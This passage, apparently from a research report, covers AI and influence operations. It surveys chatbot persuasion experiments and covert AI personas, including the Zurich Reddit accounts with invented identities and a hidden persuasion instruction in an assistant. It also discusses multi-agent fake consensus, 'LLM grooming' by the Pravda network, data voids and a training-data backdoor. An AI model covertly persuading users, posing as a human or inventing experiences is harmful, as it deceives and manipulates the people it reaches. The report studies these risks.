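Meta's commenting network, which had about 248,000 followers, is the main counterexample. Unless most of those followers were also fake, accounts that pick divisive subjects and look like local news sources can build their own audience.

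The cases suggest that, for a single article or post, access to an existing audience has mattered more than the ability to produce thousands more. Automation can still matter, because AI can help an operator get that access, as it did when Bogus Bylines fooled editors.

Automation also makes a front site easier to replace. After the BBC and Clemson University exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, its operators quickly set up several similar sites that posed as news outlets in other American cities. They could use AI to fill the new sites with news almost immediately.

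## Do messages written by AI change minds?

AI often persuades people in experiments with paid participants, where a conversation of about ten minutes with a chatbot typically moves people several points on a 100-point scale. But when researchers hid the persuasion inside eight weeks of everyday chatbot use, it had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. Fake accounts differ from both kinds of chatbot, so neither result applies to them directly.

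### How researchers measure persuasion

Persuasion experiments rely on random assignment. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people in Marrow Bay to rate the safety of their tap water from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen half then chat with an AI that argues the water is dangerous, while the other half chat with an AI about gardening. Afterwards, everyone rates the water again. If the first group averages 52 and the second 60, the AI lowered ratings by about 8 points, since only chance decided who was in which group.

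Researchers report such results in percentage points, which can mean either an average shift on the scale, as it does here, or a change in the share of people who support a policy. An average shift of 8 points may come from everybody moving a little or a few people moving a lot, so it doesn't mean that 8 per cent of people switched sides.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If ratings of the water have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 8-point shift is 0.32 standard deviations.

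In most experiments, participants give the second rating within minutes. Some researchers contact them again weeks later to see how much of the change lasts. An immediate rating may also exaggerate the effect, because people who have just heard a long argument can guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 British political issues in a study of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes, and the model was instructed to persuade the participant. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person.

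| Change | Extra shift in opinion (scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of several draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's training | 1.6 |
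| Personalising the argument | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from text. The third row describes a method that a covert operator could copy. The model wrote at least 12 drafts of each reply, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. With this method, a small open-weight model from Meta became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. An operator therefore doesn't need a leading company's best model, although collecting tens of thousands of conversations with real people would be a serious obstacle.

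Personalisation did little to make messages more persuasive, even though in some versions of the test the models were given people's age, politics, initial opinion and reasons for it. These results suggest that profiles of individual targets, like those GoLaxy planned to use, add only a little to a good general argument, at least when they contain this kind of information.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the models became less accurate as they made more claims. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points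 overall, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

The false claims may be a by-product of this approach rather than the reason it works. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence of how well a campaign built on a large lie would do.

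Between 36 and 42 per cent of the persuasive effect of a nine-minute conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

### Voters and newer models

Persuading people about political candidates is harder than persuading them about policies, because many voters have already made up their minds. In December 2025, *Nature* published experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues on national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The shift towards Harris was about four times the effect of advertisements that researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020.

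Opposition voters moved by about 10 points in Canada and Poland. The experiments don't establish why Americans moved less, but it may be because most of them already knew a lot about Trump by the autumn of 2024. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly a third of the effect lasted a month.

Facts mattered here too. The chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though all the chatbots had instructions to stay factual. The participants knew they were talking to an AI.

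Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested a campaign video and chatbots in the same experiment, which avoids the risk of comparing chatbots with older advertising results from different audiences. Some participants watched a video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay, and others discussed the idea with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. The video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so the extra time may explain some of the difference.

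Chen and colleagues then tested newer models in November 2025, on the same policy and on the minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of supporters by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These figures look larger than those in the *Science* study partly because they count people who switched sides, and a small shift in opinion can be enough to make someone switch.

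Results from the newer models also complicate the finding about facts. Instructions to use information raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. People's views tended to shift more in conversations where the model suggested a concrete step, such as calling a representative, but the suggestion may not be the cause, since a model may be more likely to propose a next step to someone who is already changing their mind.

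### AI against expert persuaders

Troll farms already employed people to argue, so anyone running an influence campaign would want to know whether AI argues better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted views by 4.6 points more.

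The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written. These debaters improved slightly, to 9.7 points, but still lost by 4.1. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace, the gap disappeared. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken a minute and a half to do it, while the AI had averaged 294 words and answered almost instantly.

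To pass as human in a live chat, an AI agent running a fake account has to give up its advantages in speed and length. If "Dana, mother of two" answered a neighbour's message with 300 well-sourced words in under a second, the neighbour would probably guess that she wasn't writing them herself. The agent has more freedom on a forum, where long replies that arrive an hour later are normal.

But even the slowed-down AI did as well as coached champions. No troll farm could hire thousands of people that good, while an agent can write 10,000 short replies for a few dollars. An operator would therefore benefit from AI because it makes skilled persuasion cheap, even if it is no better than the best people.

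### From opinions to actions

A campaign often aims to get people to do something, such as protest or stay at home on election day. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To count as having signed, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

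A persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. It also increased donations to the organisations behind the petitions, but by only about £0.08 per person in the first experiment.

The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Instructing the AI to provide information was among the best strategies for changing minds but the worst of eight for getting people to sign, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies produced the most signatures, at 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, but they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

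People who didn't already support a petition accounted for most of the change in opinion, while existing supporters accounted for most of the change in signing. Persuasion may therefore still affect people who already agree, by getting them to act. In 2016, Russian accounts mostly reached strong Republicans, whose views they could hardly change but whom they might have made more likely to act. Eady and colleagues found no sign that this happened, but those accounts posted messages and didn't hold a seven-minute conversation with each reader.

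Signing a petition also takes little effort, and the researchers paid these people to talk to the AI. Getting someone to attend a rally, or to start a conversation with the AI without being paid, is harder.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant with web search and voice input, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when people were used to the assistant, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

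For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to do this whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

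The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden instruction would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The hidden instruction's effect on opinions is barely distinguishable from chance, with a margin of error from zero to 0.069, and its 1-point effect on the vote is not distinguishable from chance.

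Lack of exposure is part of the explanation. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, because people mostly talked about other things. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story and some suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which brought the figure to 60 per cent by the end.

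Exposure explains only part of the gap between the effects of the hidden instruction and the open conversation. The hidden instruction increased the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from these additional people, it would be about twice as large among them, or 0.068, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

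| Group | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Everyone with the hidden instruction | 0.034 |
| Those who heard the argument because of it | 0.068 |
| Those with an opening for the subject in the last day before the survey | 0.099 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 |

The hidden arguments were also weak. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences mentioning basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one. The third row suggests that some of the effect may have faded before the final survey, though people's own behaviour determined who was in that group. Repetition didn't obviously help either. The researchers used earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most openings. The top third had more than twice as many covert conversations as the bottom third, but were no more persuaded.

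Another of the team's tests shows that an assistant can persuade people without their knowing that it is trying to. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, it secretly presented social media more favourably. Their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. People did need to be discussing the subject for the persuasion to work.

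Even though the hidden instruction was subtle, users whose assistant had it were slightly more likely to find the assistant biased and less willing to recommend it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people but drive others away. Velez and colleagues chose a restrained instruction and didn't train the model to persuade, so a determined company might be more persuasive. On the other hand, they chose an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, and paid them to keep using the assistant.

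### What a chatbot test says about fake accounts

A fake account can find people who are already discussing a suitable subject, whereas an assistant has to wait for its user to bring one up. Having to wait held back Velez and colleagues' assistant, but it would hardly affect the company's agents in Marrow Bay, which can search for every post about the water and reply.

AI personas face other obstacles. The platform decides who sees their replies, and readers can scroll past. A persona also starts out as a stranger, while the people in the experiment had used their assistant for a month. Most people who see a reply don't answer it, so they read one short message among many rather than having a conversation.

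The 200-word message in the *Science* study is therefore a better guide to an ordinary post than the chatbot. GPT-4o's message moved participants' opinions by 6.1 points out of 100, but they had been asked to read it. Suppose a post by Dana is just as persuasive, 5 per cent of the city's residents read it properly, and two-fifths of the effect remains after a month. The average opinion in Marrow Bay would then have moved by 0.05 × 6.1 × 0.4, or about 0.12 points.

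The calculation is very different for a small group. If forty parents in a private group each spend ten minutes arguing with an agent they believe is a neighbour, the results for conversations are more relevant. The swarm described in a January 2026 warning in *Science* would try to build that kind of relationship, and the finding about attention suggests that infiltrating communities would be more effective than flooding feeds. None of these experiments tested whether strangers online would give an agent that much of their time.

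Fake accounts also hide that an AI is writing, which may not matter much for a factual argument. Waldron describes a study in which AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they thought they were talking to a human expert. However, a persona like Dana can invent personal experience, such as her son falling ill, which a chatbot that admits to being one can't.

### Experiments on Reddit

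Researchers at the University of Zurich did test invented personal experiences on real people, without telling them. In April 2025 the moderators of ChangeMyView, the debating forum from Olejnik's persona tests, revealed that the researchers had run AI accounts there for about four months. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some accounts had invented identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

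On ChangeMyView, people who have changed their mind award the commenter a "delta". According to a draft summary of the results, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments.

The moderators objected that nobody had agreed to take part and that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. Users had discussed painful subjects with people who didn't exist. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible, and that the public needed to know about the danger. Asking for consent does make covert persuasion harder to study, but Velez and colleagues kept their persuasion hidden while telling participants that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. After the protests, the Zurich team decided not to publish.

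The result deserves little weight. Without a full paper and data, outsiders can't check the figures. People post on ChangeMyView because they are willing to be argued with, so they are unlike the average reader of a neighbourhood group. They award deltas publicly, and nobody checked a month later whether their change of mind had lasted. Human commenters also choose which posts to answer, so the comparison between them and the AI wasn't randomised. The design can't separate the effect of the AI's arguments from that of its false life stories.

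In another Reddit experiment, *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested a much simpler kind of influence. They gave users awards worth $1 each, from an account that either looked human or announced itself as a bot. A short note praised the recipient's logic, empathy or morals, or explained that they had won a lottery. Across 2,442 posts and comments, the awards did not make people more active. Lottery awards from the bot were followed by slightly less activity, but this could be chance because the researchers ran many comparisons without correcting for that.

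People did notice who was praising them, and were more likely to send a thank-you message to the account that seemed human. Oda and colleagues conclude that users may resist simple nudges but not necessarily an agent that can hold a conversation. Flattery from a fake neighbour might at least help the company in Marrow Bay start a conversation.

### Do several voices persuade more than one?

The evidence so far concerns messages from one source at a time. Synthetic consensus also depends on people changing their minds more when many accounts seem to agree. This is hard to test because more accounts usually bring more arguments, and the arguments alone might explain the result.

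Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, avoided this problem. They had 93 people discuss two social issues, one of which was self-driving cars, with one, three or five AI agents. Every group heard the same arguments, and when there were three or five agents, the agents took turns presenting them.

When three agents disagreed with a participant, opinions moved 0.51 points towards the agents' side on a six-point scale. When a single agent made the same arguments, opinions moved 0.16 points away from its side. Five agents had no greater effect than three, and more people in the five-agent group rejected the arguments. Using several agents instead of one made a difference on only one of the two issues. With about 30 people in each group, these results are suggestive at best.

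People who faced five agents felt more pressure to agree than those who faced one, but they didn't report relying more on the agents' information. That makes sense, because they knew the agents were AI. Residents of Marrow Bay who thought they were reading messages from five neighbours would have a better reason to be persuaded.

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 participants each discuss a factual question and a question of values with three AI agents over four rounds. In one version, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. In the third, two agents started out supporting the participant, then switched to opposing them one after the other.

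On the factual question, people who faced three opponents changed their answers faster and by more than the others did. On the values question, the differences were smaller and less consistent. This fits the idea that people treat agreement as evidence that a claim is true. If so, the tactic would work better for a false claim about water quality than for an argument about taxes. But the researchers measured the size of each change regardless of its direction, and some people moved away from the agents' position. People with three opponents also heard more opposing arguments, so the number of voices may not be the cause.

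Watching the supporters change sides made people more confident by the end, as though evidence were building up. But some participants found the unexplained switching suspicious. Others inferred that the agents were working together because they sounded repetitive or scripted, and held their original view more firmly. Such repetitiveness is a problem for a swarm, given how similar the campaigners' posts became in Orlando and colleagues' simulation.

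An operator can't solve the problem just by making the agents differ. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that agents pulled a group towards their preferred expression only if they used it consistently. Otherwise the human members settled on an expression among themselves. Participants were less willing to adopt an expression from a partner they thought was an AI, but more willing to adopt one that was close to what the group already used. They could therefore end up following the agents without finding them convincing.

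Earlier experiments with robots had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one study in which people did not conform to a group of robots, another in which they did, and a third in which children conformed while adults tended to resist. It also describes an experiment in which people's preferences changed more when they watched one robot persuade another than when a robot addressed them directly. A swarm could do the same by having one fake parent in Marrow Bay slowly persuade another while real parents read the exchange.

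The participants in these group experiments with chatbots knew, or could suspect, that some members of the group were AI. If people discount what they believe an AI said, a crowd of convincing fake humans could be more persuasive than these agents were. But the participants also had to sit through the whole discussion, which may have made the agents more persuasive than they would be on a neighbourhood forum, where a resident may read two comments and leave.

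## Can false stories be planted in what chatbots say?

A resident of Marrow Bay who scrolls past every post about the water may still ask a chatbot whether it is safe to drink. If the chatbot repeats the bottled-water company's story, the company reaches her without having to compete for her attention. Chatbots do sometimes repeat published falsehoods, mainly when few reliable pages cover the subject or when the question is worded as if the falsehood were true. They do so much less often in response to ordinary questions, and there is little evidence that anyone has broadly changed chatbots' answers by flooding the web with propaganda.

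### Training data and web search

A false story can get into a chatbot's answer through the model's training data. Much of that data comes from the web, and a model may learn a falsehood that appears there. It can then repeat it without a link to the source.

A false story can also get into a chatbot's answers through web search. Many chatbots look for relevant pages when someone asks a question and base their answers on what they find. This is much faster than getting a story in through training, since a page can affect answers as soon as the search engine lists it. It is also easier to stop, because a company can block a website from its search results, whereas DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) argues that removing something a model has learned requires training it again, at great expense.

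Search is most vulnerable when few reliable pages exist for a query, a situation called a data void. A question about whether vaccines cause autism brings up hundreds of medical pages, but one about whether Marrow Bay's new treatment plant leaks a particular chemical might bring up only the city's website and whatever the company has published. If the city hasn't mentioned the chemical, the chatbot may have only the company's version to summarise.

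### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the first of these sites in February 2024. Software fills the sites entirely with translated copies of articles from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels.

The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) estimated the network's output by counting articles on ten of its 97 sites over 48 hours. The ten sites published 2,134 articles, which the Project scaled up to more than 3.6 million a year for the whole network. The estimate is rough, because one Serbian-language site produced over half of the sample. It is probably too low, because the sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.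 Later reports often give 3.6 million as the number of articles published in 2024, but the Project counted articles in early 2025.

Few people read these sites, which have no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. The American Sunlight Project therefore suggested that the network was writing for machines. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material to make large language models more likely to reproduce a narrative. It also considered that the network might simply want to saturate the web, or might hope that people will believe a claim they have seen in several places. *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* mentions a fourth explanation, that the network is a performance meant to convince Western observers of Russia's influence.

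Some Russian operators want to influence chatbots. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), the documents describe plans for fake think tanks and Wikipedia-style websites to influence search engines and chatbots. The German project alone was meant to have about 200,000 pages. At least three of the Wikipedia-style sites went online before their hosting provider blocked them. Like GoLaxy's papers, the documents show what the agency wanted but not whether the plan worked. They also don't show what the Pravda network is for.

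### Why the audits disagree

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, made the grooming theory famous in March 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. Daly, a reporter for United24 Media, writes that NewsGuard asked each chatbot about each of 15 claims in three ways: in neutral words, in words that assumed the claim was true, and in words meant to draw out the falsehood. Of the 450 responses, 48 per cent debunked the claim and 18 per cent gave no clear answer, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

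Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a far lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each of the four chatbots every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported the false claim.

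The wording of the questions explains part of the gap. The Harvard study's questions were all neutral, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", while two-thirds of NewsGuard's were slanted. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) measured the effect of slanted wording by asking four chatbots 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. The chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions, 18 per cent of answers to biased ones and 24 per cent of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

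But adding slanted questions raised the overall rate in that audit only from 11 to 18 per cent. A similar proportional increase would raise the Harvard study's 5 per cent to about 8, still far below 33. This comparison is only approximate, because citing a source isn't the same as repeating a falsehood. NewsGuard also tested six more chatbots than the Harvard study, and some of those may have done worse. NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of questions or its scoring rules, as Alyukov and colleagues complain, so outsiders can't work out what caused the rest of the gap.

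Whether chatbots linked to Pravda sites also depended on how well known the claim was. Three of the Harvard study's questions were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers linked to a Pravda site. The other ten questions were about more obscure claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Of the 320 answers to these, 34 linked to a Pravda site, and 28 of those came from Copilot. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the links better than grooming does, because successful grooming should affect answers to all kinds of questions. That argument is reasonable for web search, but links can't show what a model learned in training.

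The highest repetition rates come from an audit that deliberately looked for data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. One was that Russia had captured a Ukrainian village called Volnoye. Claude repeated the claim it was asked about in 70 per cent of 128 answers, and Mistral did so in 71 per cent.

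GDI counted an answer as repeating the claim even if it included a warning. For example, when asked about Volnoye, Claude reported the Russian defence ministry's announcement but added that it had found no independent confirmation, which is probably the best answer available. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28 per cent and Mistral in 48 per cent. That is about 20 and 34 per cent of all the answers, still much higher than in the Harvard study. Mistral's answers to the Volnoye question also varied over eight attempts, from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact.

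By contrast, Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, rather than testing a few chosen claims. They put the questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 per cent of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. This is the best evidence on what a typical user would see, although the software's questions may differ from those people ask.

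| Audit | Questions | Answers | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 Pravda claims, each in three wordings | 450 | Repeated the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 neutral questions, mostly on obscure claims | 416 | Supported the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions in five languages | 300 | Cited a Russian state-linked source | 18% |
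| GDI | Questions built from data voids | 256 | Repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70–71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 generated questions | Nearly 90,000 | Agreed with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

NewsGuard also regularly tests chatbots on false claims of all kinds, using ten claims, each worded three ways, according to Euronews (2025). NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent a year later. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a share of just over 28 per cent.

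These rates are too unstable to show a trend. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a failure rate of 25 per cent, down from 40 per cent the month before, counting refusals to answer as well as repeated false claims. Each test uses only ten claims, so a single claim repeated by every chatbot would add ten percentage points to the rate.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

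In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested how six chatbots handled 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. They asked each chatbot a neutral and a leading question about every narrative, for a total of 30 questions. On average, the chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

They also failed less often than search engines. NPR counted a search as a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked the narratives most of the time, but those in Microsoft's Bing usually didn't. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context.

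Some failures are hard to classify, as one of Meta AI's answers shows. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*. *Le Point* had never reported this; the story came from a fake video that used the magazine's name. Meta AI did mention that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

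Publishing accurate information seems to help, though not always. Research by Morgan Wack and others, reported by NPR, found that AI tools made more errors when reliable sources were scarce, and that fact-checks could greatly improve a model's answers once they were in its training data. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models repeated false claims even after it had published articles about those claims.

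### State media and the language of the question

The Pravda network accounts for very little of the Russian propaganda that chatbots cite. Maristany de las Casas found only two links to it in 300 answers. Most of the other Russian propaganda the chatbots cited came from state outlets such as RT and Sputnik or from other sites linked to the Russian state.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) found the same pattern in 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6 per cent of answers cited sources owned or influenced by a hostile state, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The Pravda network made up 1 per cent of those citations.

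AI search tools probably cited these sources because they choose from whatever exists in the language of the question, and Russian state media publish a great deal in Russian. Data voids can't be the main explanation, since these sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. The rate also didn't rise before the election, as it might have if someone had been running a campaign. The answers were generally factual, but they rarely included anything to show voters that a source was state-owned.

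Blocking known propaganda sites may not change chatbots' answers much. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites almost disappeared from its search results, but Claude agreed with the false claim about as often as before. The test covered only 34 pairs of answers.

### Poisoning the training data

DFRLab looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A monthly crawl covers roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in the same crawl, they would make up about one page in 50,000. They could still matter on subjects that few other sites cover.

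DFRLab's tests support a narrower claim than its conclusion that training data has "already been compromised". The researchers gave an older Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening of an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to the Doppelganger campaign, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Most Pravda articles were too recent for the test. The test also doesn't show how a model would answer a question about the laboratories, because the model may also have learned many articles that refute the false one.

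DFRLab also cites an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model with 13 billion parameters. That number isn't directly comparable to the 40,000 Pravda articles, because the experiment trained the model to produce gibberish when it saw a rare phrase. Nothing else in the training data used that phrase, so no other documents counteracted the 250.

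Changing a model's answers about a real subject is harder, because the false documents have to outweigh everything else the model has learned about it. A trigger also works only when someone types it, but a propagandist wants the false answer to appear when people ask in their own words. So the experiment gives no reason to think that 250 articles could make a model repeat the claim that Ukraine hosts American weapons laboratories. They might work better for a story about the Marrow Bay plant, which hardly anyone else has written about.

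Governments that control a country's media can affect what chatbots say without planting false stories. NPR describes a *Nature* study in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

Developers can reduce the problem by filtering their data before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data. According to DFRLab, smaller developers rely most on public archives and are also the least likely to filter them carefully.

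### How many people get news from chatbots

Roughly one in ten Americans get news from chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited by Riddle, a website about Russian affairs. More people probably see AI-written answers about the news, because search engines now show them to people who never open a chatbot. Google displayed an AI summary for all but three of NPR's questions, and users can't turn the feature off. According to GDI, 60 per cent of searches end without a click on any link, so many people may never see the sources behind an answer.

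Suppose Marrow Bay has 100,000 adults, one in ten of them get news from chatbots, and one in twenty of those, or 500 people, ask about the treatment plant. If 5 per cent of the answers supported the company's story, as in the Harvard study, 25 people would receive one. If the question concerned a data void and the chatbot did as badly as Mistral, which presented the claim as true in about 34 per cent of its answers, about 170 people would. None of these audits measured how many people would believe such answers.

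The company's fake accounts could lead more people to ask. A parent who reads Dana's post about a chemical in the water may well check it with a chatbot, and if the company has just invented the story, there will be no reliable pages about it yet.

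## What state is the online information ecosystem in?

An information ecosystem is everything people rely on to make, find and check information, including platforms, news outlets, AI systems, rules and other people. The online ecosystem is in mixed condition. AI wrote or edited the text on about a quarter of web pages, false posts about health and war are common on some platforms, and trust in news is at its lowest since at least 2015. Covert campaigns and AI agents probably account for only a small part of this, but the usual measurements miss some of the harms that agents are most likely to cause.

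In a healthy ecosystem, a resident of Marrow Bay could find out, with reasonable effort, whether her tap water is safe. Nobody measures that directly, but researchers do measure how much content is false, how much is machine-made, how much of each people see, whom people trust, and whether they can tell real from fake. These measures can move in different directions. For example, a web full of accurate AI-written pages about plumbing would contain a lot of machine-made content but very little that is false.

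### False posts on six platforms

*Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) is the broadest recent audit of false content. It comes from SIMODS, a European project led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, and covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain during October 2025.

The team searched for about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. The searches returned about 3.3 million posts with a total of 18 billion views. A language model filtered out irrelevant posts. The team then drew 500 posts for each platform in each country, weighted by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be picked as one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers then judged each post. The false share is the number of false or misleading posts divided by the total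 number of false, misleading, credible and unverifiable ones.

| Platform | False or misleading | 95% confidence interval | False posts with AI-made images or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 22.6–27.5% | 24% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 13.2–16.8% | 7% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 10.6–13.9% | 19% |
| X | 10.6% | 9.0–12.2% | 4.4% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 6.5–9.2% | 2.6% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0.5–1.5% | None found |

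In the first round, in spring 2025, TikTok's share was about 20 per cent and YouTube's about 8.5 per cent. The other platforms' shares have barely changed.

TikTok's figure of about a quarter covers only videos on the five chosen subjects, not everything people watch there, such as music, sport and jokes. If one in 20 of the videos a person watches is about these subjects, about one in 80 would be false. Half of the keywords were also terms that often appear in misleading claims, such as "climate scam", which probably raises the rate. Comparisons between platforms are imperfect because only LinkedIn supplied the random sample of posts that the team requested, and the team had to rely on search tools for the others.

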